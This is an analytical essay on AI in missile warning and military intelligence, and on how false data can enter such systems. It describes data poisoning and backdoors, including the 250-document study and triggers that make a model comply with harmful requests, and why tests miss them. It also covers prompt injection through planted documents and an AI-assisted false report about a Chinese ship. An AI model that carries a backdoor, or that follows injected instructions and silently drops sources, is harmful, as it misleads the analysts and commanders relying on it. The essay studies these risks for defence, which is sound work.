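In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was collecting proposals for a much broader system. The software would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. It would alert human operators and also feed automated command systems. The unit's solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for results within five seconds of data arriving, and preferably two. Companies are working on related products. Northrop Grumman, for example, announced in July that it would work with an AI firm, Camgian, on air and missile defence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space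 and missile threats* (2026).

American missile defences already use data from the early-warning system, so software built for one could influence the other, although the solicitation never mentions nuclear warning. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

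US Strategic Command has said it wants to use AI, but has been vague about where. In 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* summarises an August 2026 speech by his successor, Admiral Richard Correll. Correll wanted to combine space-based sensors with intelligence sources to detect threats better, and said AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst. He also warned that adversaries use deception against sensors and that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions.

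Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. On the public evidence, false data is more likely to reach AI in intelligence work than in the software that declares a missile attack. In 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship proved false.

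Much less is publicly known about Russia and China. Richter and Tom found that Chinese military researchers have published proposals to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, but these proposals may never become working systems. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment would not stop an AI system from giving the decision-maker false information. Whether Russia uses machine learning in its warning system is unclear. Automated classification is not new there, since Soviet satellites misclassified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines in 1983.

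### Four places where false data can enter

An attacker could corrupt an AI system's training data, its live sensor readings, the documents it retrieves or the public material it collects, and these attacks require very different levels of access.

Corrupting training data is called data poisoning. The missile-track filter learned from operational logs, which an outsider would find hard to reach. If someone changed enough of the labels in such logs, the software could learn to discard a certain kind of real missile. An adversary also adds to the logs without breaking in, because every missile it tests becomes an example. In theory it could plan its tests to shape what a filter treats as normal, but there is no public evidence that any country has tried.

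Even if the model is sound, an attacker can mislead it through its live sensor data, either by altering readings on their way to the model or by arranging for the sensor to observe something misleading. Machine-learning systems are particularly vulnerable because small changes to an input can sometimes cause a large error. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and the Federation of American Scientists' memo lists them among the ways to distort early-warning analysis. The same input might not fool a human officer, but the officer would never see the track if a filter had already discarded it.

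Many language models also search a collection of documents before answering a question. If somebody has planted a false report in the collection, the model may repeat it accurately and give a wrong answer. A sentence hidden in a planted document can also work as a command, because language models receive their instructions and the retrieved text together and do not reliably separate the two. This attack, called prompt injection, could cause the model to leave other reports out of its summary, and the analyst would have no sign that anything was missing.

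Attackers need the least access to plant false open-source material, such as news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images, because anyone can publish it. Correll said other states are trying out deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns to manipulate perceptions. Fabricated public material is unlikely to be mistaken for a missile track, so its effect on warning would be indirect, though it could still be serious.

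In the earlier Bayes example, the same alarm was far more likely to be real in a crisis hour than in a quiet one. An attacker who used false intelligence to convince officers that an enemy was preparing to strike could therefore make an ordinary false alarm believable. Warning systems produce false alarms regularly, so the attacker would not have to tamper with the warning system. The attacker could not predict when a false alarm would occur, which makes this a poor method for a state that wants a particular result. It is more worrying as an unintended effect of a campaign with another purpose.

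### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier studies of poisoning attacks on language models assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. Companies train these models on huge quantities of text, so that requirement could make poisoning seem impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

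Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

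One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up a smaller and smaller share of the training text. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model divides text:

| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
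| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the text, roughly how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of at least 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase was more than 200 for every model size by the end of training.

The same pattern held for other backdoors. In one set of experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply when the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. A developer therefore cannot count on diluting false data with a large amount of good data.

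These results don't establish 250 documents as a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one would need more documents, and whether a backdoor planted early would survive the safety training companies normally do afterwards. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. Their largest model was small by 2026 standards, and they put the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, without having to get them past any checks.

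The experiment also does not indicate how many false tracks would corrupt a missile filter, which is a different kind of model trained on data that the public cannot edit. It applies more directly to language models that summarise intelligence, particularly if a military contractor adapts a commercial model first trained on the public web. The contractor could then inherit a backdoor even if it guarded its own classified data perfectly.

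### Why ordinary tests can miss the problem

A normal test measures how often a model is right on a sample of typical cases, so a backdoored model can pass if the sample doesn't contain the trigger. In the safety-training experiments, the poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests of ability. They also usually behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would probably have found nothing.

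False labels can make an accurate model look worse than a corrupted one. Developers often set aside part of their data for testing, and if someone has falsified labels throughout the data, some of the test labels will be wrong too. Suppose that 1,000 test tracks include 20 real missiles wrongly labelled as false alarms. A model that had learned the wrong labels could score 100%. A model that classified every track correctly would be marked wrong on those 20 and score 98%, so developers comparing the scores would choose the corrupted model.

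Testing the model does not help if the only problem is false live data, because the model is working as designed. Similarly, while the alarms at Natanz were receiving recorded readings, an inspection would not have found a fault in the alarm thresholds.

The Defense Innovation Unit wants vendors to document their training and test data and to show that their software works on representative cases. Its published requirements don't include tests with deliberately falsified data, although the unit promises more details to the vendors it selects. It also wants the software to continuously update its models of weapons' performance and to capture its analysis for use in training. If false data got through once, later versions could learn the resulting errors, and cleaning the original source would not be enough to remove them.

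### When several sources become one

Schneider worried that someone could alter the result after a processing hub had compared its sources. When AI combines the sources, a false one could also change how the software interprets a true one.

Suppose a satellite detects a weak heat source that could be a missile or a fire, and a planted intelligence report claims that missile crews in the area are preparing to launch. An officer who received the two separately could see that the heat was ambiguous and that only the report pointed to a launch. Fusion software might use the report to classify the heat as a probable missile and issue one high-confidence alert. The officer would then appear to have a satellite detection supported by intelligence, even though the software classified the heat as a missile only because of the report. If the report were true, the same inference would be useful, and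 making such inferences is one of the main reasons for combining sources.

Repetition can mislead the software in a simpler way. Suppose analysts start with a 1% estimate that a country is preparing to attack, and each independent report is four times as likely to appear if the country is preparing as if it is not. Five such reports would raise the probability to about 91%. If all five repeat the same social media post, they should count as one report, which would raise the probability to only about 4%. Human analysts also make this mistake, but software that processes thousands of documents could make it much faster and attach a precise confidence score to the result.

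The Defense Innovation Unit requires transparent reasoning and provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from. With good records, an analyst could see that the five reports have one origin. But the records would have to go back to the original post, not just to the five agencies that passed it on, and someone would need time to read them. A system designed to deliver results in two to five seconds, partly to other machines, may leave little time for that.

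### The case that AI would make false data easier to detect

The argument for using AI in warning is that it could compensate for the weaknesses of the people and equipment now doing the job. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and that AI could check sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate a malfunction. It could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and combine more satellite, radar and intelligence data than human analysts can process in a crisis. Hays adds that AI tools could detect jamming or spoofing of communications and route messages around it faster than human operators.

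This case is strongest for accidental faults. In June 1980, software comparing the command posts' displays would probably have flagged the random missile counts within seconds, before anyone started a bomber's engines. It would work equally well at any hour. Sensor data also contains many regularities, such as background noise and small timing differences, that a person would never notice and an attacker might fail to imitate. Software that learned these regularities could catch some false data that passes the residual test used in power grids.

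But a capable attacker would try to imitate them, and might have similar software to practise on. Comparing signatures has the same limitation. A fabricated launch based on a known missile's signature would match, while a genuine launch of a new missile might not.

Systems that look for unusual patterns are also hard to prepare for a nuclear attack. Test launches provide plenty of data on single missiles, but nobody has data from a real mass attack. Such an attack would look unlike anything the system had processed before, so the software might classify it as a malfunction. Setting the software to accept more unusual data would reduce that risk, but it would also make a fabricated attack more likely to pass. Commanders face the same trade-off when two sensors disagree, and AI doesn't remove it.

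Supporters also expect AI to give decision-makers more time. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests it could do this by processing satellite and radar data faster. On Blair's timeline, a satellite detects the missile after one minute and the warning teams report their confidence after four, so faster software could save at most about three minutes between those steps. That would be a large addition to the seven minutes a president has to deliberate.

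But software cannot bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner. If officers used the saved time to call the president earlier, the warning would rest on satellites alone for longer. The saved time would protect against false data only if leaders used it to wait for the radars. Hays warns that using automation to speed up the process could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first report, and he recommends putting resilience ahead of speed.

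Correll suggests using AI to spot signs of change much earlier, which would avoid this problem because days of warning would leave time to check the evidence. Whether people checked it would depend on how much they trusted the AI system.

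## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026

Intelligence analysts usually have more time than missile warning crews, but the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check the evidence. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

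This was an error, not an attack, and no published account suggests that an adversary fed the chatbot false data. The planned operation was a boarding at sea and did not involve nuclear forces. But a false statement from an AI system did pass through a military organisation and cause aircraft to take off.

### From the manifest to the aircraft

The analyst worked for a special operations command and was looking at intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its declared cargo. This intelligence originated with US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and gave the wrong answer about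 the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

At each step, somebody could have asked a question that might have exposed the error:

| Step | What someone could have checked |
|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo as weapons components | Which item on the manifest this refers to, and which document or intercept says so |
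| AI turns the answer into a standard report | Whether every statement has a source other than the chatbot |
| The report circulates across the military | Whether anyone besides the analyst has seen the evidence, and whether another agency has evidence of its own |
| Forces prepare to board and aircraft take off | Whether the original intelligence supports the report |

Officials finally made the last of these checks, which was enough to stop the operation. The military had apparently held the evidence of the error from the beginning, so officials did not need to inspect the ship or wait for new intelligence.

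The chatbot's answer was easiest to check at the start, when the analyst also had the intelligence. Later readers had a finished report and would have had to ask for the material behind it. They also had more reason to assume that someone else had already checked. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, or on whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states that the analyst did not detect the mistake.

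### Why the format mattered

People who read an answer in a chatbot's window at least know that an AI model produced it. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that such models were best treated like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of great insight but also of making things up. Few commanders would send up aircraft on information from a source they viewed that way.

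The second use of AI removed this warning sign. The Maritime Executive says the report was formatted like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) also concludes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

Readers had some reason to trust the format. When a trained person had to write every standard report, the format was modest evidence that somebody had spent time on the contents. But AI can produce a report in the same format in seconds from a claim that nobody has examined.

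Readers might be slow to adjust, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 95% of standard reports are accurate when people write them all. AI then starts drafting a fifth of them, and only 70% of its reports are accurate. Overall accuracy falls to 90%, a change a busy commander could easily miss. But each AI-drafted report is six times as likely to be wrong as one written by a person. If the two kinds look the same, the commander can't tell which reports need extra checking. Labels could help if people applied them honestly.

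NORAD's routine test messages caused a similar problem in June 1980, when a few wrong digits made them look like real attack warnings. Officers could check the satellite data directly, but the people who received the report about the ship had no comparable display and had to trace the report back to its sources.

The analyst's use of AI for formatting was probably not unusual. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* reports that the Pentagon had promoted its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, for researching topics and formatting documents, though nobody has established that the analyst used it. According to a Pentagon figure cited by TechRadar, more than 1.3 million personnel used the platform within five months. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and have no single standard for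 verifying the tools' output.

Some officials also complained that AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. That is an impression from colleagues, and experiments are a better measure of how much people defer to AI.

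However, the format may not have been the main reason commanders believed the claim. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that Washington had gone to war vowing not to let Tehran have nuclear weapons. American officers would have feared a ship carrying nuclear components through the region, and they may have thought they had little time to stop it. They might have acted just as quickly on a badly formatted email. The public accounts don't show how much the format mattered compared with the claim itself.

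### How well established is the story?

The story depends on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the relevant paragraphs from CNN. All four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. CNN asked the Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command about the episode, but neither replied.

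CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, which chatbot the analyst had used, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Without knowing the tool, outsiders cannot tell whether the error came from an old and unreliable model, a poor question or a misleading source. CNN's sources called the error a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a language model generates without support from its source material.

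Many other outlets retold CNN's account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some also altered or added details. One CNN source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but TechRadar attributed these remarks to two people. It also changed the alleged nuclear components to nuclear arms in its headline. The Maritime Executive added that the ship continued its voyage, which is plausible, but the other retellings don't mention it.

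The claim that the report almost started a war is the weakest part of the story, because it rests on one person's judgement about what China would have done. The Maritime Executive made the more cautious prediction that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. A fight at sea could have followed if the crew had resisted or Chinese warships had been nearby, but a war, let alone a nuclear one, would have required many further decisions.

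The preparations are better supported, because several people described them. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate with unrestricted access. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, refers to a "potential" hallucination, so they did not treat the cause as settled either.

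It is also unclear how common such errors are. One source told CNN that this was not an isolated case in the intelligence community. The public heard about this one because it got as far as a military operation and somebody talked to reporters. Analysts may catch most errors within minutes, or other false reports may still be in the files because nobody has had reason to reopen them.

### What a planted document would have changed

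If an adversary had published a false document about the ship and the chatbot had found it among its open sources, the analyst might have sent out the same report. Officials would then have had more trouble discovering that the report was wrong.

If a chatbot has invented a claim, readers can catch it by looking for the supporting document and finding none. That check would fail against a planted document, because they would find a source that matched the report. The manifest would not show whether the report was true, because a real smuggler would also have declared an innocent cargo. Officials would have had to find out who had published the document and whether anyone else could confirm it, perhaps with aircraft already waiting.

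Asking a second chatbot would also be less useful for catching a planted document than for catching an invented answer. Two models might well invent different cargoes, and the disagreement would be a warning. If both found the same planted document, they could give the same false answer, like two alarms triggered by one corrupted feed, and an analyst who did not look at the sources could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

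There is some evidence that published falsehoods affect chatbots in this way. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 leading AI tools on ten false claims favourable to China. In response to typical questions, the tools repeated the false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributed the difference to the media the tools draw on in each language.

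Those claims were about subjects that states and news outlets write about a great deal. One false page about an obscure cargo ship would be repeated less, but there would also be fewer accurate sources to contradict it. The audit doesn't show which effect would be stronger, or how a military tool with access to classified data would have performed.

The classified data would have been an obstacle for the attacker, because the chatbot in the real episode also used signals intelligence, which an outsider cannot edit. Intercepts showing an ordinary commercial voyage might have led the chatbot to discount the planted document or the analyst to doubt it. But in the real episode, the chatbot reached a false conclusion despite having access to such material.

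The attack would also have worked only if an analyst asked about the right ship, the chatbot found the document and commanders acted on the result. Each of these could easily fail. But an attacker would lose much less from a failed attempt than from a failed false missile warning. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, an attacker might be able to test a false document beforehand on the public version of a similar model, whereas Stuxnet's developers needed a working cascade of centrifuges to test their malware.

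A motive for faking a cargo record is easier to imagine than one for faking a nuclear attack. A government at war with the United States might welcome a confrontation between Washington and Beijing, and faking a cargo record would not risk nuclear retaliation against its own territory the way faking a missile track might.

Investigators might never discover an attack. Chatbots are known to make things up, so an official who found a false AI-assisted report might blame the chatbot and look no further. Similarly, the centrifuges at Natanz had always broken often enough for sabotage to look like ordinary breakdowns to the engineers there.

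### The school strike in Minab

In February 2026 an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. The senators mention it alongside the ship as another possible failure of military AI. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a Russian-language article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, gives a death toll of nearly 200 children and adults. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* cites a figure of 123 children from a letter by House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia.

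According to CNN, as summarised in Report, American commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. An investigation's early findings also suggested that old information was used to prepare the target list. Both points are preliminary, but they suggest that outdated data and a disregarded warning contributed to the strike.

AI's role is much less certain. The senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data, but Gulf News notes that the material they released does not independently establish this. Raskin and Garcia list the strike as an example of AI misuse, but elsewhere in their letter they say only that the public has a right to know "if" a chatbot's faulty advice led to the deaths.

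Outdated data is also different from corrupted data. A record that described a building correctly years ago can remain unchanged, so a test for tampering would find nothing wrong. An attacker could exploit this by blocking updates to a target database without changing its contents. By Langner's account, Stuxnet's later version similarly left old rotor speeds in the controller's memory. Nobody has suggested that anyone blocked updates before the Minab strike.

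Officials re-examined the report about the ship late, but they stopped the operation when they found the error. At Minab, by contrast, commanders went ahead with the strike despite a warning, if CNN's account is right. Another check on the data might have made no difference there, because the commanders already had a reason to distrust it.

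## Experiments on people given wrong AI advice

Nobody knows whether the analyst who misreported the Chinese ship's cargo would have made the same mistake without a chatbot. Experiments can answer that kind of question, because the researchers know the right answer and decide when the AI will be wrong. The researchers look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, or to miss what the machine does not flag. The participants include doctors, army cadets and members of the public, all working in conditions very different from those of a missile warning crew.

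### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the plane was out of view. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

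Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, people who knew least about AI switched in about 20% of rounds, those with moderate knowledge in about 25%, and those who knew most in about 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with no knowledge of AI tend to distrust it, while a little knowledge makes them overconfident in it. These figures compare different people, so they do not show that training would change how often a given person switches.

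Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because about half of the advice was correct and people were right to take it. The task was also hard, and participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice, so these adults are a poor guide to how trained officers would respond.

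Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. This time they looked separately at rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could see enough of the plane to know it. After adjustment for differences such as sex and AI background, cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of these rounds and the comparison group in 18.2%.

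The cadets' training in AI and high-stakes decisions may explain the gap, though Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the test three years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar. The cadets were student volunteers earning a little course credit, so their results may not apply to serving officers.

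### Doctors who saw the AI's answer

Radiologists have much more expertise with mammograms than the public had with aircraft. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

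| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists in the last group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They still got most of the ratings wrong when the AI was wrong. But there were only five of them, and the researchers simulated the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to medical practice.

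Researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%.

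The group given flawed advice still got sound advice on half of its cases, so the drop on the other half was probably larger than these averages show. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, although this was optional. Participants had more than twelve minutes per case, well over the seven minutes a president would have to deliberate on Blair's timeline, so extreme haste cannot explain their mistakes.

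### How many errors does the AI add?

Neither experiment included doctors working without AI. Correct advice probably raised the scores used for comparison, so part of each gap may reflect the loss of good advice and only the rest the harm done by bad advice. A fairer measure compares people who receive a wrong output with people who judge the same cases unaided. If *w* is the share who accept the wrong output, and *b* is the share who make the same error without AI, the amplification is:

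*A* = *w* − *b*

It is zero if the AI makes no difference, and negative if a wrong answer from the AI somehow makes people more careful.

Both numbers are available in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023). They analysed five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists had no AI the first time. The other three times, they saw results from a simulated AI system that was wrong on 12 X-rays, calling four cancers normal and eight cancer-free X-rays abnormal.

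| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed | Amplification | Unneeded scans | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | – | 51.4% | – |
| AI result, to be kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 30.3 points | 86.0% | 34.6 points |
| AI result, to be deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 24.0 points | 80.5% | 29.1 points |
| AI result kept, with a box around anything suspicious | 20.7% | 18.0 points | 80.5% | 29.1 points |

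The unneeded scans show why the subtraction matters. The radiologists went along with 86% of the AI's false alarms, but they would have ordered a scan for more than half of those patients anyway. But *A* can understate the AI's influence when people already make many mistakes, because they have fewer correct judgements left to lose. Dividing *A* by 1 − *b* gives the share of correct judgements lost, which in the second row of the table is about 31% for the cancers and 71% for the false alarms.

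These figures are rough because four cancers and five radiologists give only 20 readings in each condition. The 95% confidence interval for unneeded scans without AI runs from 19% to 82%. But an older experiment that Bernstein and colleagues cite found an effect in the same direction. When computer software failed to flag a cancer on a mammogram, 21% of readers using the software found it, compared with 46% of a separate group without it, an amplification of 25 points.

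Experience seems to reduce the effect of wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' judgements of brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of ratings showing any suspicion rose by 40 percentage points among inexperienced readers and 13 among moderately experienced ones, but did not change among very experienced ones. Each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, and Dratsch and colleagues found a less encouraging result for the most experienced readers.

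In the aircraft test, people answered before they saw the advice, so the share who switched to a wrong answer is roughly the amplification. It was about 8 percentage points for the cadets and 18 for the public. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) similarly found that wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements by 28 pathology experts at a rate of only 7%.

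These effects may be smaller partly because the cadets and pathologists had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas Bernstein's radiologists saw the AI's result along with the X-ray. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible guess. If it is right, missile warning is closer to the radiologists' case, where the effect was larger, because software sorts the tracks before an officer sees them.

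Bernstein and colleagues falsified the AI's advice but left the X-rays alone, so the radiologists always had accurate evidence. If someone poisoned only the AI model, an officer who could look at genuine satellite data would be in a similar position. But if an attacker falsified the satellite data, an officer without AI would see the same false missiles. Suppose 60% of officers would believe them unaided and 70% with AI. The amplification would be only 10 points, even though most officers would believe in a nonexistent attack with or without AI. Low amplification therefore doesn't mean that corrupted data is harmless.

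A high figure also doesn't mean that officers would be better off without AI. The radiologists in Bernstein's study were more accurate with correct AI advice than they were alone, so a system that is rarely wrong could reduce the total number of errors. The overall error rate is a reasonable guide to the risk from accidental faults, but it is less reassuring against an attacker, who would try to make the AI wrong in the case where an error would do the most damage.

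### Analysts at work

Some analysts do catch an AI system's mistakes on the job. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where staff investigate alerts about possible intrusions into computer networks. In seven cases, the assistant judged the activity malicious but the analyst closed the case as benign. Six of these were judgement calls. In the seventh, the analyst rejected a conclusion based on a misreading of the alert, which mentioned known malware as background information. The assistant wrote as though the malware had been found on the computer under investigation.

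This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but a list of disagreements cannot include errors that analysts accepted. The mistake was also fairly easy to catch, since the assistant's own draft included the fact that nothing matching the malware was running on the computer.

*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that analysts looking for crimes by the same offender often compared the AI's suggestions with their traditional analysis of the offender's behaviour.

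A planted document is harder to catch than an AI system's own mistake. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI in intelligence work, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of using such systems responsibly. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a test in which ten expert reviewers judged planted reports about cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. That is too few reviewers to establish how often analysts in general would be deceived, but the result suggests that expert review is weak protection against reports written to look real.

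### Players who trusted people more than machines

A crisis game run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, seems to contradict the medical experiments, because its players expressed more confidence in human sources than in machine ones. The researchers did not measure the difference. In the game, described in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), players advised a leader during a crisis involving four fictional countries. In successive rounds, they considered AI that combined data, supported decisions and helped choose targets. They also dealt with attacks on the decision-support system.

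People can express distrust of AI in a discussion without rejecting its answer in a particular case. A doctor might call AI unreliable in general but accept a diagnosis that looks plausible. Some of the game's players were not comfortable using the AI but wanted to leave it running during the crisis to see how accurate it was. A real adviser who did the same would see its outputs and might find them hard to ignore. Stated caution still has some value. The cadets were more likely than the public to worry about the dangers of AI, and they also followed wrong advice less often.

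The results probably also depended on who played the game. AI researchers took part and asked technical questions about how the systems worked. Wehsener and colleagues think a group of decision-makers with little AI knowledge would probably have produced very different results. The policy specialists who took part tended to distrust systems they found hard to understand, much like the people in the nine-country experiment who knew least about AI and switched less often than those who knew a little more.

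Wehsener and colleagues suggest that greater familiarity with AI may lead policymakers to use it in an informed way. But familiarity could also remove their distrust before it improves their judgement. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. Telling people that an algorithm is well tested might not work as intended either. In the nine-country experiment, this description made people who already trusted AI more willing to follow the algorithm, but made less difference to people who distrusted AI.

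In that experiment, people switched most often for the human analyst when both advisers had supposedly undergone extensive testing, but more often for the algorithm when both were still in testing. The game's players doubted whether anyone had tested the AI systems adequately, so this comparison doesn't fully explain their preference for human sources, but it shows that people's trust depends on more than whether the adviser is a machine.

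Time pressure could be another difference between a discussion and a real crisis. Rosbach and colleagues found that it did not make pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists relied more on AI when they had less time. Its unaided participants also performed worse under time pressure, and AI seemed to offset some of that decline. Time pressure can therefore raise both terms in the amplification formula, so its effect on the difference between them is hard to predict.

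The players also knew which information came from a machine. Distrust of AI can protect people only if they know they are reading its output, and the commanders who received the report about the Chinese ship apparently did not know. If they preferred human sources, they might even have trusted the report more.

### When operators reject accurate data

The game's players worried a great deal about data poisoning, especially where leaders relied on a single system that combined several sources. They asked how anyone could be sure the system was clean, and some suggested returning to the last trusted dataset, without knowing whether that was technically possible. The discussion also covered the possibility that policymakers would mistrust a system "when correct, and trust it when incorrect".

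Distrust helps only if people can tell which outputs to reject. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 reports are false, and operators who used to believe all of them learn of a breach. If they then reject 40% of the reports without being able to tell true from false, they will avoid 20 errors but discard 380 accurate reports.

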